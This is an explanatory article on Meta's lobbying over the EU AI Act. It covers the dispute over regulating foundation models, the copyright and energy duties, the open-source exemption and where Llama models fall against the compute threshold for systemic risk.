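# Meta's lobbying on the EU AI Act and the regulation of foundation models

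## How the AI Act came to cover foundation models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, reached a political deal on it in December 2023 and adopted it in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts conditions on others, and sets binding rules for the large models on which chatbots and many other products run. The Commission's proposal had no such rules for models. Negotiators fought over the model rules for much of 2023, and technology companies lobbied heavily on them, including Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops the Llama language models.

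### A law about uses

The European Commission built the Act around what people do with AI. Its guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk. The top level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, whose use can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies may sell these systems if they meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Below that level, companies only have to make clear to users of some systems that they are dealing with a machine, and most systems face no requirements. The Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the negotiations.

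The scheme follows EU product safety law. It treats the company that puts an AI system on the market like the manufacturer of a toy or a machine, responsible for the finished product. A firm that supplied only the model inside the product just had to cooperate. This seemed reasonable in 2021, because the Commission mostly had in mind narrow models that did little more than classify images or text. A company building a high-risk product could get the information it needed from its supplier.

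Foundation models fitted poorly into a system that graded risk by use. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks; researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021. Examples include Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT at the time of the negotiations. The same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and its developer can't know at release which its customers will want, so there is no single use by which to grade its risk. If the law regulates only a hiring tool built on the model, the whole burden falls on the tool's maker, which may not know what data the model was trained on.

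Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) argued this point in December 2023. It added that model developers often have enough bargaining power to dictate the contracts that smaller firms might otherwise use to get answers. The opposing view was that a model harms nobody until someone puts it to use, and that the Act already covered the dangerous uses. Most of the dispute described below was between these two positions.

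### The Council's draft and the Parliament's

The EU's national governments were the first to address general-purpose AI, and their position changed as the Council's six-month presidency rotated among them. Under Slovenia in 2021, the draft excluded general-purpose AI altogether. France brought it back in 2022. The Council settled its position under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

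That position contained a new Article 4b on general-purpose AI systems. Some of the requirements for high-risk systems would apply to a general-purpose system that might become part of a high-risk one. Under the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the Commission would first consult, carry out an impact assessment and then write secondary legislation on how the requirements should apply. This postponed the argument, probably on purpose, since the governments already disagreed. The position also left a large gap, because a provider could avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

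The Parliament was slower, and so it had time to take ChatGPT into account. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its draft Article 28b put duties directly on the providers of foundation models, before anyone had built a product on them. The full text appears in Knowledge Ecology International's *New EU AI legislation*. A provider would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
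- use only datasets under proper governance, which included checking the sources for suitability and bias;
- test the model for performance, safety and cybersecurity, with independent experts involved in the evaluation;
- limit and measure energy use;
- write technical documentation for the companies building on the model, and keep it for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

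Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Article 28b covered every foundation model, whatever its size or the risk it posed, including models released under a free and open-source licence. The Parliament exempted open-source AI components elsewhere in its text, but it did not extend that exemption to foundation models.

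### The trilogue

In mid-June 2023, with two drafts of the Act written, the EU began the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on the final text of a law. Meta's 134-page document on the Act dates from that September, when the talks were well under way.

The Commission verbally proposed the idea that eventually settled the matter at the session of 2 and 3 October. Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023) relays the press account. All foundation models would follow basic good practice, such as documentation and testing. Models with a significant impact would face more requirements, possibly including external audits. The threshold for significant impact was still undecided, though one source suggested size. Gulf News compared the plan to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms,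 which keeps its strictest controls for the largest companies. The negotiators wanted to regulate models like GPT-4 without imposing too much paperwork on startups. After the next session, on 24 October, a deal along these lines looked close.

Negotiations broke down in the second week of November, when France and Germany said at a technical meeting that they wanted the rules for foundation models withdrawn. The Parliament's team reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that when he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at 10% at best (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

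In a joint paper on 18 November, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" as an alternative. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities and limits, and a governance body could check them. There would be no sanctions at first, though a system of penalties could follow later. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* says the penalties would apply only to repeated breaches.

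The three governments argued on principle that the risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself", so a law about risk should regulate applications. They also objected to writing "un-tested norms" into law. They were fairly open about having an industrial reason too. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) that Europe could compete in "the top AI league worldwide" only if it confined its rules to applications. France and Germany argued that the draft would hurt home-grown companies, and the French startup Mistral was the obvious example. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, noted that Mistral's lobbying was led by Cédric O, a cofounder who had been President Macron's digital minister until the year before. Germany's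 favourite was Aleph Alpha, which had money from the industrial groups SAP and Bosch.

It's hard to say how much of the governments' position came from the principle and how much from the companies, since both led to the same demand. The strongest visible push against rules for models in November 2023 came from governments with European firms to protect, and any account of Meta's influence has to include their role.

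Businesses were also divided. According to Stanford CRFM's survey of positions, written on 1 December, model developers in the trade association DigitalEurope argued against a two-tier regime, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. The split makes sense because smaller firms mostly build on other companies' models and would be left with the duties if the developers had none.

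On 19 November the Commission tried to rescue the talks with a compromise text. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term the final Act uses for roughly the same thing. Under this text, makers of particularly powerful models would have to document them and accept official monitoring. The Parliament rejected self-regulation alone. Voss replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was already asking for. A further meeting on 27 November ended without agreement. The Parliament's negotiators offered to accept codes of conduct if they came with basic duties and with binding rules for models that posed systemic risks. The Spanish presidency answered that it did not intend to go beyond codes, as Agence Europe reported in *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking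 for solutions to break deadlock*.

Yet the text that the presidency sent to the governments the next day went further. This note of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), merged elements of Articles 4b and 28b. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate it, document it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Providers could still use codes of practice to show compliance. The presidency called the obligations "very limited".

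In the note, the presidency also asked the governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models that posed no systemic risk. But earlier in the month it had proposed abolishing the exemptions for open-source models, as Mangin reported in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

The last round of talks began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December and ended shortly before midnight on Friday 8 December, after more than 37 hours of negotiation with a break. The negotiators settled the rules for models in the first sitting, which lasted 22 hours, and spent the rest mainly on banned practices and national security. France, Germany and Italy got the codes they wanted, but as a supplement to the law. They had also wanted a period without sanctions, but the deal set fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the Act's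 obligations. Agence Europe concluded that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed".

### Two tiers and a threshold

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission added that a model generally counts if training it took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

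Under Article 53, the basic tier, all providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Some freely licensed models are exempt from the first two duties. Under Article 55, the second tier, providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models, must also evaluate and stress-test those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. Providers in both tiers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply.

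| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Council presidency, 28 November 2023 | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All models | All models | All models, with an open-source exemption |
| Public summary of training data | Generative models, copyrighted data only | All models | All models |
| Model evaluation | All models | All models | Systemic risk only |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | All models | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only |
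| Cybersecurity | All models | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only |
| Separate duty of data governance | All models | None | None |

Agence Europe's verdict therefore needs qualifying. The Parliament won binding law for foundation models, but it gave up a good deal on how many of them would carry the heavier duties, and it lost its data governance rule.

Article 51 largely determines which models fall into the upper tier. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. During the trilogue, the negotiators had considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26. The presidency's note had used 10^26, alongside a second test of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The final figure is a tenth of the presidency's, so it covers more models, and the number of business users became one of several factors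 that the Commission may weigh.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold. Its question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), described the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which at that time came from a handful of companies.

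Training compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argues that the threshold will lose its value over time, because smaller models trained on more and better data can already outperform larger ones. The Act's definitions are also somewhat circular. High-impact capabilities are those that match the capabilities of the most advanced models, and systemic risks are the risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Yet most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models. The threshold is still practical because developers can estimate training compute without any agreement on what a systemic risk is.

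The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Meta's stake in them differed from OpenAI's and Google's because it released the weights of its Llama models (the trained numbers that make a model work) for others to download and run. OpenAI and Google offered GPT-4 and PaLM 2 mainly through online interfaces they controlled. Meta therefore had less control over what happened to a model after release and stood to gain much more from any exemption for open models.

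## What Meta asked for in September 2023 and what became of it

Meta sent EU governments a 134-page document setting out its requests. The document copied the layout of the table that the trilogue negotiators were using, known as a "four-column document". Each row of such a table holds one provision of the law. The first three columns show the Commission's, the Parliament's and the Council's versions, and the negotiators fill in the fourth, the "draft agreement", as they settle each row. The negotiators' table was long. The Council of the EU (2023) referred governments to rows 541b to 541aa when it briefed them on testing AI systems outside the laboratory.

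Meta replaced the draft agreement with a column headed "Meta's suggestion". It rewrote dozens of articles and sub-articles and gave reasons for the changes. Officials could have copied any of these changes directly into a negotiating position.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained the document through freedom of information requests to the Swedish government, along with papers from Google and Microsoft. It published the papers and discussed them in *Byte by byte*, which came out during the deadlock of November 2023. The group is openly hostile to the companies, and its view of their influence needs separate treatment. But the papers are the companies' own, so they are good evidence of what the companies wanted.

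Meta based its document on three principles: the Act should not create a separate regime for foundation models, cover copyright, or duplicate other EU laws. Meta also objected to environmental reporting. It added two proposals for open models in case the Act did create a separate regime.

### The case for regulating uses

The argument against a separate regime for foundation models goes roughly like this:

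1. A foundation model is not risky in itself.
2. Risk arises from the context in which someone uses the model.
3. A law about risk should place its duties where the risk arises.
4. So the Act should regulate uses of AI and have no special rules for models.

The conclusion depends on the third step, which people who make the argument tend to leave unsaid. Other companies made the argument before Meta did. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on applications rather than the technology, according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, and OpenAI had said the same shortly before it released ChatGPT.

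A model is not risky in itself, in the sense that a file on a disk harms nobody, but the developer's choices in training determine what the model can do and which faults it passes on. If a model has learned from its training text to associate engineering with men, every hiring tool built on it starts with that bias. Meta seemed to accept something like this. Its *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, also from September 2023, describes layers of safeguards that a developer can build in, "starting with the training of the model". This is compatible with thinking that most of the danger comes from use, but harder to reconcile with thinking that there is nothing to manage at the model stage.

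Google conceded more. In its October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, it opposed most of the rules under discussion but accepted that a model can have harmful capabilities before anyone deploys it. It recommended that the Act "remain open to certain non use-specific risks".

The claim that risk depends on context also had support outside the industry. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) argued that some interventions work better downstream of the model. For example, a propagandist who uses a language model still needs somewhere to post the results, and a social network may be better placed to stop the campaign than the model's developer. The paper also found little evidence so far of marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add to that of closed models and older technology. *Regulating ChatGPT*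 (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) argued that the dispute over regulating models directly in the AI Act was distracting lawmakers from a more pressing problem, the moderation of AI-generated content under the Digital Services Act. That argument only partly suited Meta, because the Digital Services Act regulates Facebook and Instagram.

The weakest step in the argument is the unstated assumption that if all harm occurs in use, the user should carry all the duties. This doesn't follow, because it may make more sense to put the duties on whoever can prevent the harm most easily. The maker of a hiring tool doesn't know the training data and usually can't retrain the model. It can test the outputs and add filters, but then a thousand such firms each have to find the same fault. They also couldn't count on developers to tell them about it. A Stanford study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found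 that developers rarely disclosed adequate information about the data, computing power and deployment of their models.

Meta had a better answer to this than OpenAI did. A firm that downloads a Llama model can inspect the weights, train the model further on its own data and run its own tests without asking permission, so it can repair more than a customer of GPT-4 can. It still couldn't check the original training data, which Meta had not released. The same access also lets other people remove safeguards. Google argued in its October paper, without naming Meta, that a less capable model might be more dangerous if its form of release "may allow for the removal of built-in safety filters". The argument suited Google commercially, because it kept its best models behind its own interfaces, but it was fair. If a developer loses control of a model at release, one can conclude that the duties should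 fall on the people who then use it, or that the last good chance to check the model is just before release.

The negotiators refused Meta's request and gave the Act two tiers of duties for models. By the end of November 2023, hardly anyone in the negotiations was still asking for no duties on models at all. Stanford CRFM found transparency duties for models in the Parliament's position, the Spanish presidency's proposal and the joint paper from France, Germany and Italy. The heavier tier covers far fewer models than the Parliament wanted, but the Act selects them mainly by their capabilities, which is incompatible with the argument for regulating uses rather than models.

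### Copyright

Corporate Europe Observatory quotes Meta as telling the governments that the AI Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". The provision at issue was the Parliament's Article 28b(4)(c), which required providers of generative models to publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

There is a reasonable argument behind the slogan. The EU's 2019 copyright directive already contained two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. One covers scientific research, and the other covers any purpose unless the rightholder opts out (European Copyright Society, 2025). Meta could argue that a product safety law was a poor place to adjust a balance that lawmakers had struck in a copyright law. The trade association CCIA argued much the same in Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act Under Threat from Pointless Copyright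 Demands*, adding that the new duties would harm European AI developers.

The Parliament's wording was also impractical. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (2023) called an earlier version of the duty "impossible to comply with". Copyright arises automatically when someone writes or draws something original, and there is no general register of protected works, so a developer that has collected billions of web pages has no reliable way to sort the protected ones from the rest.

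But an opt-out is little use to a novelist who can't find out whether a developer respected it. That was the argument for disclosure, which doesn't require any change to copyright law. The Parliament's draft, which Freshfields quotes, applied "without prejudice to national or Union legislation on copyright". It did not change what developers may copy and required them only to disclose what they had used. Meta's objection would have been strong against a rule that rewrote the copyright exceptions, but it looks rather weak against a duty to publish a summary. Meta also had a more direct interest, because rightholders were already suing it, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a public summary of training data could help people who bring such cases.

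Meta lost on copyright by a wide margin. The Parliament had proposed one copyright duty, and the trilogue produced two. The new one tied the Act explicitly to the opt-out in the 2019 directive, and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI and copyright* predicted that it would significantly strengthen the position of creators. According to Pinsent Masons, Article 53(1)(c) of the final text requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the use of state-of-the-art technology to identify opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) requires a public summary of the content used for training. The negotiators broadened this duty to cover all training content, so developers no longer have to sort protected from unprotected material, which was impossible. Both duties also apply to open models.

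The dispute continued in March 2025, when three French associations of publishers and authors filed a complaint against Meta in a Paris court over its use of their works in training, citing the AI Act, according to JURIST's *France creative sector brings copyright action against Meta under EU AI Act*. The Act's duties for models did not apply until that August. In July 2025 the Commission published the voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it agree not to bypass restrictions on scraping or collect material from piracy sites, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected to the code as a whole, saying it contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

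### Overlap with other EU laws

Many in the industry held that the AI Act should not duplicate other laws. CCIA Europe (2023) made regulatory overlap one of the three themes of its recommendations for the trilogue in July. For Meta, the most important overlap was with the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and Instagram. Two of the Parliament's additions to the high-risk category were closely related to these platforms' business.

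One addition concerned recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the posts a user sees. The Parliament wanted to classify these systems as high-risk when very large social media platforms use them, as Deloitte (2023) noted in May. The charge of duplication had substance here, because the Digital Services Act already requires these platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. They must also assess the risks their systems pose to society, including to elections, and undergo independent audits every year. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) treats the Digital Services Act's transparency rules as a response to AI that is dangerous because of how widely people use it, a danger that the AI Act recognises only in part.

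High-risk status, though, would have required checks before a platform put a system into service, whereas the Digital Services Act mostly deals with the effects of a platform that is already running. Whether those checks would have justified a second set of paperwork is open to argument. The negotiators dropped the Parliament's entry, and the final Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, doesn't mention the platforms' recommender systems. This is the clearest match between Meta's principles and the law, but YouTube and TikTok also gained from it.

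The Parliament's other addition, on elections, stayed in the final Act. Point 8(b) of Annex III, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers AI systems "intended to be used for influencing" elections, referendums or how people vote. It leaves out systems whose output voters never see directly, such as software that helps a party organise its campaign. The European Commission's *Recital 62* page explains that the entry is meant to protect the right to vote from undue outside interference. The recital also states that the entry applies without prejudice to the EU's separate regulation on political advertising, so the legislators knew about the overlap and accepted it.

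Meta has since reduced its exposure to that overlap. It announced in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) that it would stop carrying such advertisements in the EU because of the advertising regulation, whose limits on targeting it considered unworkable.

Whether the election entry covers a system depends largely on the word "intended". Facebook's feed may well affect how people vote, but Facebook does not run it for that purpose. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines exclude general recommender systems that happen to recommend political content, although they state that such systems can influence political opinions. The guidelines also exclude general-purpose AI systems with sufficient safeguards against electoral use. The research programme AlgoSoc had listed the election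 entry among the ways the Act would make generative AI in campaigns safer, but under the guidelines the entry would provide less of that protection than the Act's text alone suggests.

None of this is in force yet. The Commission was due to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, and the rules for most high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027, according to European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026). If the guidelines stay as drafted, Meta will have failed to get the wording it wanted but will still have avoided most of the consequences.

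### Energy and the environment

The Parliament's Article 28b would also have required developers to use applicable standards to cut energy use, resource use and waste, and to build models whose consumption could be measured and logged, according to Slaughter and May's *It's not easy being green*. Meta and Google objected to environmental reporting. Microsoft preferred the term "energy efficiency" to "environmental impact". Energy efficiency is the narrower idea, since an efficient model can still consume a lot of electricity if enough people use it.

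Opponents of such duties often said that measurement was too complicated and would burden small firms. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a group that studies automated decisions, replied that easy methods already existed for tracking energy, carbon emissions and water. This seems right for energy used in training, since a company that pays for thousands of processors over several months knows roughly how much power they draw. Water and the minerals in hardware are harder to track because suppliers hold much of the information.

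The requirements that survived are modest. In its note of 28 November 2023, the presidency of the Council of the EU asked governments only whether they could accept adding energy measurement to the codes of practice for models with systemic risk. The final Act went somewhat further. Annex XI includes a model's known or estimated energy consumption in the technical documentation, and a provider that doesn't know the figure may base it on the computing resources used. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request, but need not publish it. The final text dropped the Parliament's duty to reduce consumption and any general duty to report on water or waste. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) calls the Act's climate provisions substantial, which is generous for the provisions on models. Providers of models that qualify for the open-source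 exemption don't have to record the energy figure, because the exemption covers technical documentation.

### What Google and Microsoft wanted

Microsoft and Google made most of the same requests as Meta. All three companies opposed the copyright summary. Microsoft called it "disproportionate and burdensome" and Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. All three also wanted to weaken or remove the environmental duties, and they preferred rules on how AI is used, at least as a starting point.

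They differed on what to accept if the law covered models anyway. Microsoft welcomed the Parliament's approach as "more targeted" than the Council's, which it feared would classify many harmless general-purpose systems as high-risk. It then asked the governments to remove the references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market. By 13 October it was arguing for rules that covered only the most capable models. Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models and had the staff to handle compliance, so rules limited to a few models would not have troubled it much.

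Google began in September by arguing that the law should cover only the most capable models, and only when they were deployed for high-risk uses. Most of its October paper argued against thresholds. Google said that two models might use the same amount of computing power in training even though only one had been carefully tested, and that small models such as Llama and Mistral 7B were already performing surprisingly well for their size. It also objected to counting users, because a handful of users in a critical sector could do more damage than millions using a model for trivial tasks. Google wanted regulators to test what models could do, which it compared to crash-testing cars instead of inspecting how the factory makes them. It admitted that there was no agreement yet on which tests to use.

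Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Google called for the rejection of the tier for advanced foundation models, but the October paper is more accommodating. It outright rejects a different tier, for "general purpose systems at scale", which would have depended on how widely people used a system. For the most advanced models, it proposes a voluntary code of practice, drawn up by the Commission with industry and experts. The Act has such a code, but as a way to comply with binding duties, and it kept the compute threshold that Google had argued against.

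Meta's distinctive concern was open models. Google and Microsoft had little reason to ask for an exemption that would mainly help a competitor, and Google's remark about safety filters shows that it had some reason to argue against one. Article 53(2) of the Act exempts developers of open models from only some duties, provided that the licence allows "access, use, modification and distribution" and the developer publishes the weights, according to the text quoted in inno3's *Open source and AI*.

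| Meta's request | Final provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No separate regime for foundation models | Article 53 for all general-purpose models, Article 55 for those with systemic risk | Refused |
| No copyright duties in the Act | Copyright policy and public training-data summary, Article 53(1)(c) and (d) | Refused |
| No duplication of other laws: recommender systems | Very large platforms' recommender systems left out of Annex III | Met |
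| No duplication of other laws: elections | Kept in Annex III, point 8(b); draft guidelines exclude general recommender systems | Refused in the text, partly met in the draft guidelines |
| No environmental reporting | Energy consumption in the technical documentation, Annex XI; no duty to publish or reduce it | Partly met |
| Failing the first request, an exemption for open models | Article 53(2) lifts some duties, but not the copyright ones, and excludes models with systemic risk | Partly met |

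## The open-source exemption and Meta's Llama models

In its document, Meta offered EU governments two ways to ease the rules for open models if the Act did regulate foundation models separately. One was to exempt providers who released their models under "open source or similarly permissive licences". The other was to apply the Parliament's Article 28b only to closed models and add a new Article 28c, with lighter duties, for open ones.

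The words "similarly permissive" mattered to Meta because an exemption for open-source licences alone might have excluded its own models. Anyone could download Llama 2 for free, but its licence banned some uses and let Meta refuse permission to the largest companies. The Open Source Initiative, a US body that maintains the standard definition of open source, had said in July 2023 that the licence did not meet that definition.

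### Inspection and repair

Both proposals assume that outsiders can inspect an open model and fix the problems they find. There is a lot of truth in this. Training a model further costs a fraction of building it, and by mid-2023 developers had adapted open models from EleutherAI, a research group that began with volunteers, to languages such as Spanish and German.

But weights reveal less than source code does. A programmer can usually work out from the source code why a program misbehaves, whereas a model's faults often come from its training data. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a position paper published with five other organisations in July 2023, gives the example of Lensa, an app that turned people's photos into glamorous portraits and produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used the image model Stable Diffusion, whose training dataset was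 public, so a reporter could search it and find images that encouraged the behaviour. Nobody outside Meta could do this with Llama 2, because Meta had published the weights but not the training data.

Llama models are also harder to repair than open-source software. Someone who fixes a security hole in open-source software can send the fix to the project's maintainers, who can pass it on to everyone. Meta trains each Llama release itself, and outsiders have no comparable way to get a repair into the official weights. If a bank trains a bias out of its copy of Llama, the repair applies only to that copy.

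Meta can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded either. It can offer them a better version but can't make them use it, whereas a company that runs a model behind its own interface can change it or switch it off overnight. The Act lets the Commission ask a provider to recall a model from the market, but for an open model this would only end the official distribution.

How much the open-source exemption matters depends on how dangerous the model is. *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act* describes critics who feared that rules would harm small developers relying on open models, and others who wanted targeted measures against misuse. Both could be right about different models, and a law could leave small models mostly alone while still requiring checks before anyone releases a very capable one.

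### What other open-source advocates wanted

The July 2023 paper came from Hugging Face and GitHub, two of the main sites for sharing models and code, together with EleutherAI, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future. They agreed with Meta that Article 28b suited closed commercial models and would be too burdensome for open ones. In practice, they argued, a quality management system requires a finished product and staff who know the law, and groups that borrow computing time can't measure their energy use because somebody else runs the machines. They also said it was unclear who in an informal collaboration would keep documents for ten years, since a group may have no legal entity, as was the case for EleutherAI for nearly three years.

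None of this described Meta, which had lawyers and its own data centres and was very likely to still exist in ten years. Open Future even warned that these duties would strengthen the dominance of large technology companies by deterring open-source developers.

The coalition also accepted much more regulation than Meta did. It proposed baseline duties for every foundation model on the market or in service, covering risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and the Parliament's special duties for generative models. The special duties included a summary of copyrighted training data, which Meta wanted to keep out of the Act. The remaining duties would have applied only to models in commercial use or above a threshold set by the AI Office. Open Future later noted that the Commission's two-tier proposal of October 2023 resembled this plan.

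It is unclear whether the exemption the coalition wanted would have covered Llama. The coalition did not want sharing models on public repositories to count as commercial activity, but it was mainly thinking of research collaborations, and Meta had released Llama 2 for commercial use.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was closer to Meta on licences. Its *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* asked for special treatment of free and open-source licences "as well as other permissive licenses". But Mozilla wanted duties proportionate to what the developers could manage, rather than none. *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead*, from the Mozilla Foundation, called for a robust baseline of due diligence and said that self-regulation had repeatedly failed.

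Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had a business more like Meta's. It accepted robust oversight of commercially released models but objected to uniform rules. Its paper *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* pointed out that the Parliament's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, implied that a free model on a repository was not "on the market". The binding articles did not imply this, so Stability AI proposed changes to settle the point.

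*Statement GPAI AI Act* (2024), by the French association Hub France IA, is the closest parallel to Meta's idea of a separate Article 28c. Under its scheme, developers who published the model, documentation of their risk analysis and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. Closed models would undergo outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards.

Many others also asked for special treatment for open-source models, but far fewer asked for a complete exemption. The coalition wanted to classify models by commercial use or by a threshold, while Meta's proposals classified them by how developers released them. Under Meta's first proposal, a model as capable as GPT-4 would have been exempt from Article 28b if its developer had published the weights online under a suitable licence.

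### The exemption as adopted

The exemption that the presidency of the Council of the EU suggested in November 2023 already did not cover models with systemic risk. After the deal in December, POLITICO published a draft of the compromise. Creative Commons' *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version Appears to Include Promising Changes* (2023) judged the draft promising compared with the Parliament's text, but warned that the details could still change that assessment. In its reading, the Act would not apply to merely sharing or collaborating on an AI system under an open licence. It would cover such a system only if the system belonged to a regulated category and somebody sold it or put it into service.

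This became Article 2(12), which covers finished AI systems rather than models. Under the text given in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not apply to systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50, which cover chatbots and AI-generated content. Most of the Act's duties for systems apply to those categories, so the exception "ultimately has little practical effect", as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) concludes. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists Article 25(4), but that provision applies to suppliers of components for high-risk systems and excludes general-purpose models.

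The exemption relevant to Llama, in Article 53(2), releases providers of qualifying open models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. Article 54(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54*, exempts non-EU providers of such models from appointing a representative in the EU. All providers of qualifying open models must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and cooperate with the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 53* shows that the 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the Article 53(2) exemption.

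*Recital 102* justifies the exemption by treating open models as highly transparent if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. There is then less need to require documents about them. *Recital 104* adds that publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data went into it or whether the developer respected copyright, so the two copyright duties remain.

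This logic is reasonable, but the Act follows it only in part. The technical documentation also covers how the developer trained and tested the model, which the weights don't reveal either. The coalition had been willing to accept documentation duties for every foundation model, arguing that any successful open-source project needs good documentation anyway. For models below the systemic-risk tier, the Act therefore requires less of open developers than several leading open-source organisations had offered to accept.

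The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, because transparency doesn't make a dangerous model safe. Publishing a model's weights reveals a lot about it, but the developer may not have tested whether it can help someone build a weapon. The provider of such a model must therefore meet all the duties of both tiers. One of these, the cybersecurity duty, fits open models badly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this duty is partly meant to prevent theft, and there is little point in guarding a file that anyone can download. The duty still makes sense before release, while the developer is deciding whether to publish the weights.

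Developers can also lose the exemption by making money from the model. Under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, this includes charging for the model, selling support tied to it, and using personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. Hosting a model on an open repository does not count as making money from it.

### Llama and the compute threshold

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

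Meta's *Llama 2* paper of July 2023 gives 70 billion parameters for the largest model and 2 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23

This is about a twelfth of the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

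That is nearly four times the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and an error of that size would still leave the total well above the threshold. The formula may also slightly underestimate the total, because providers must count later fine-tuning and the computing power used to generate private synthetic training data.

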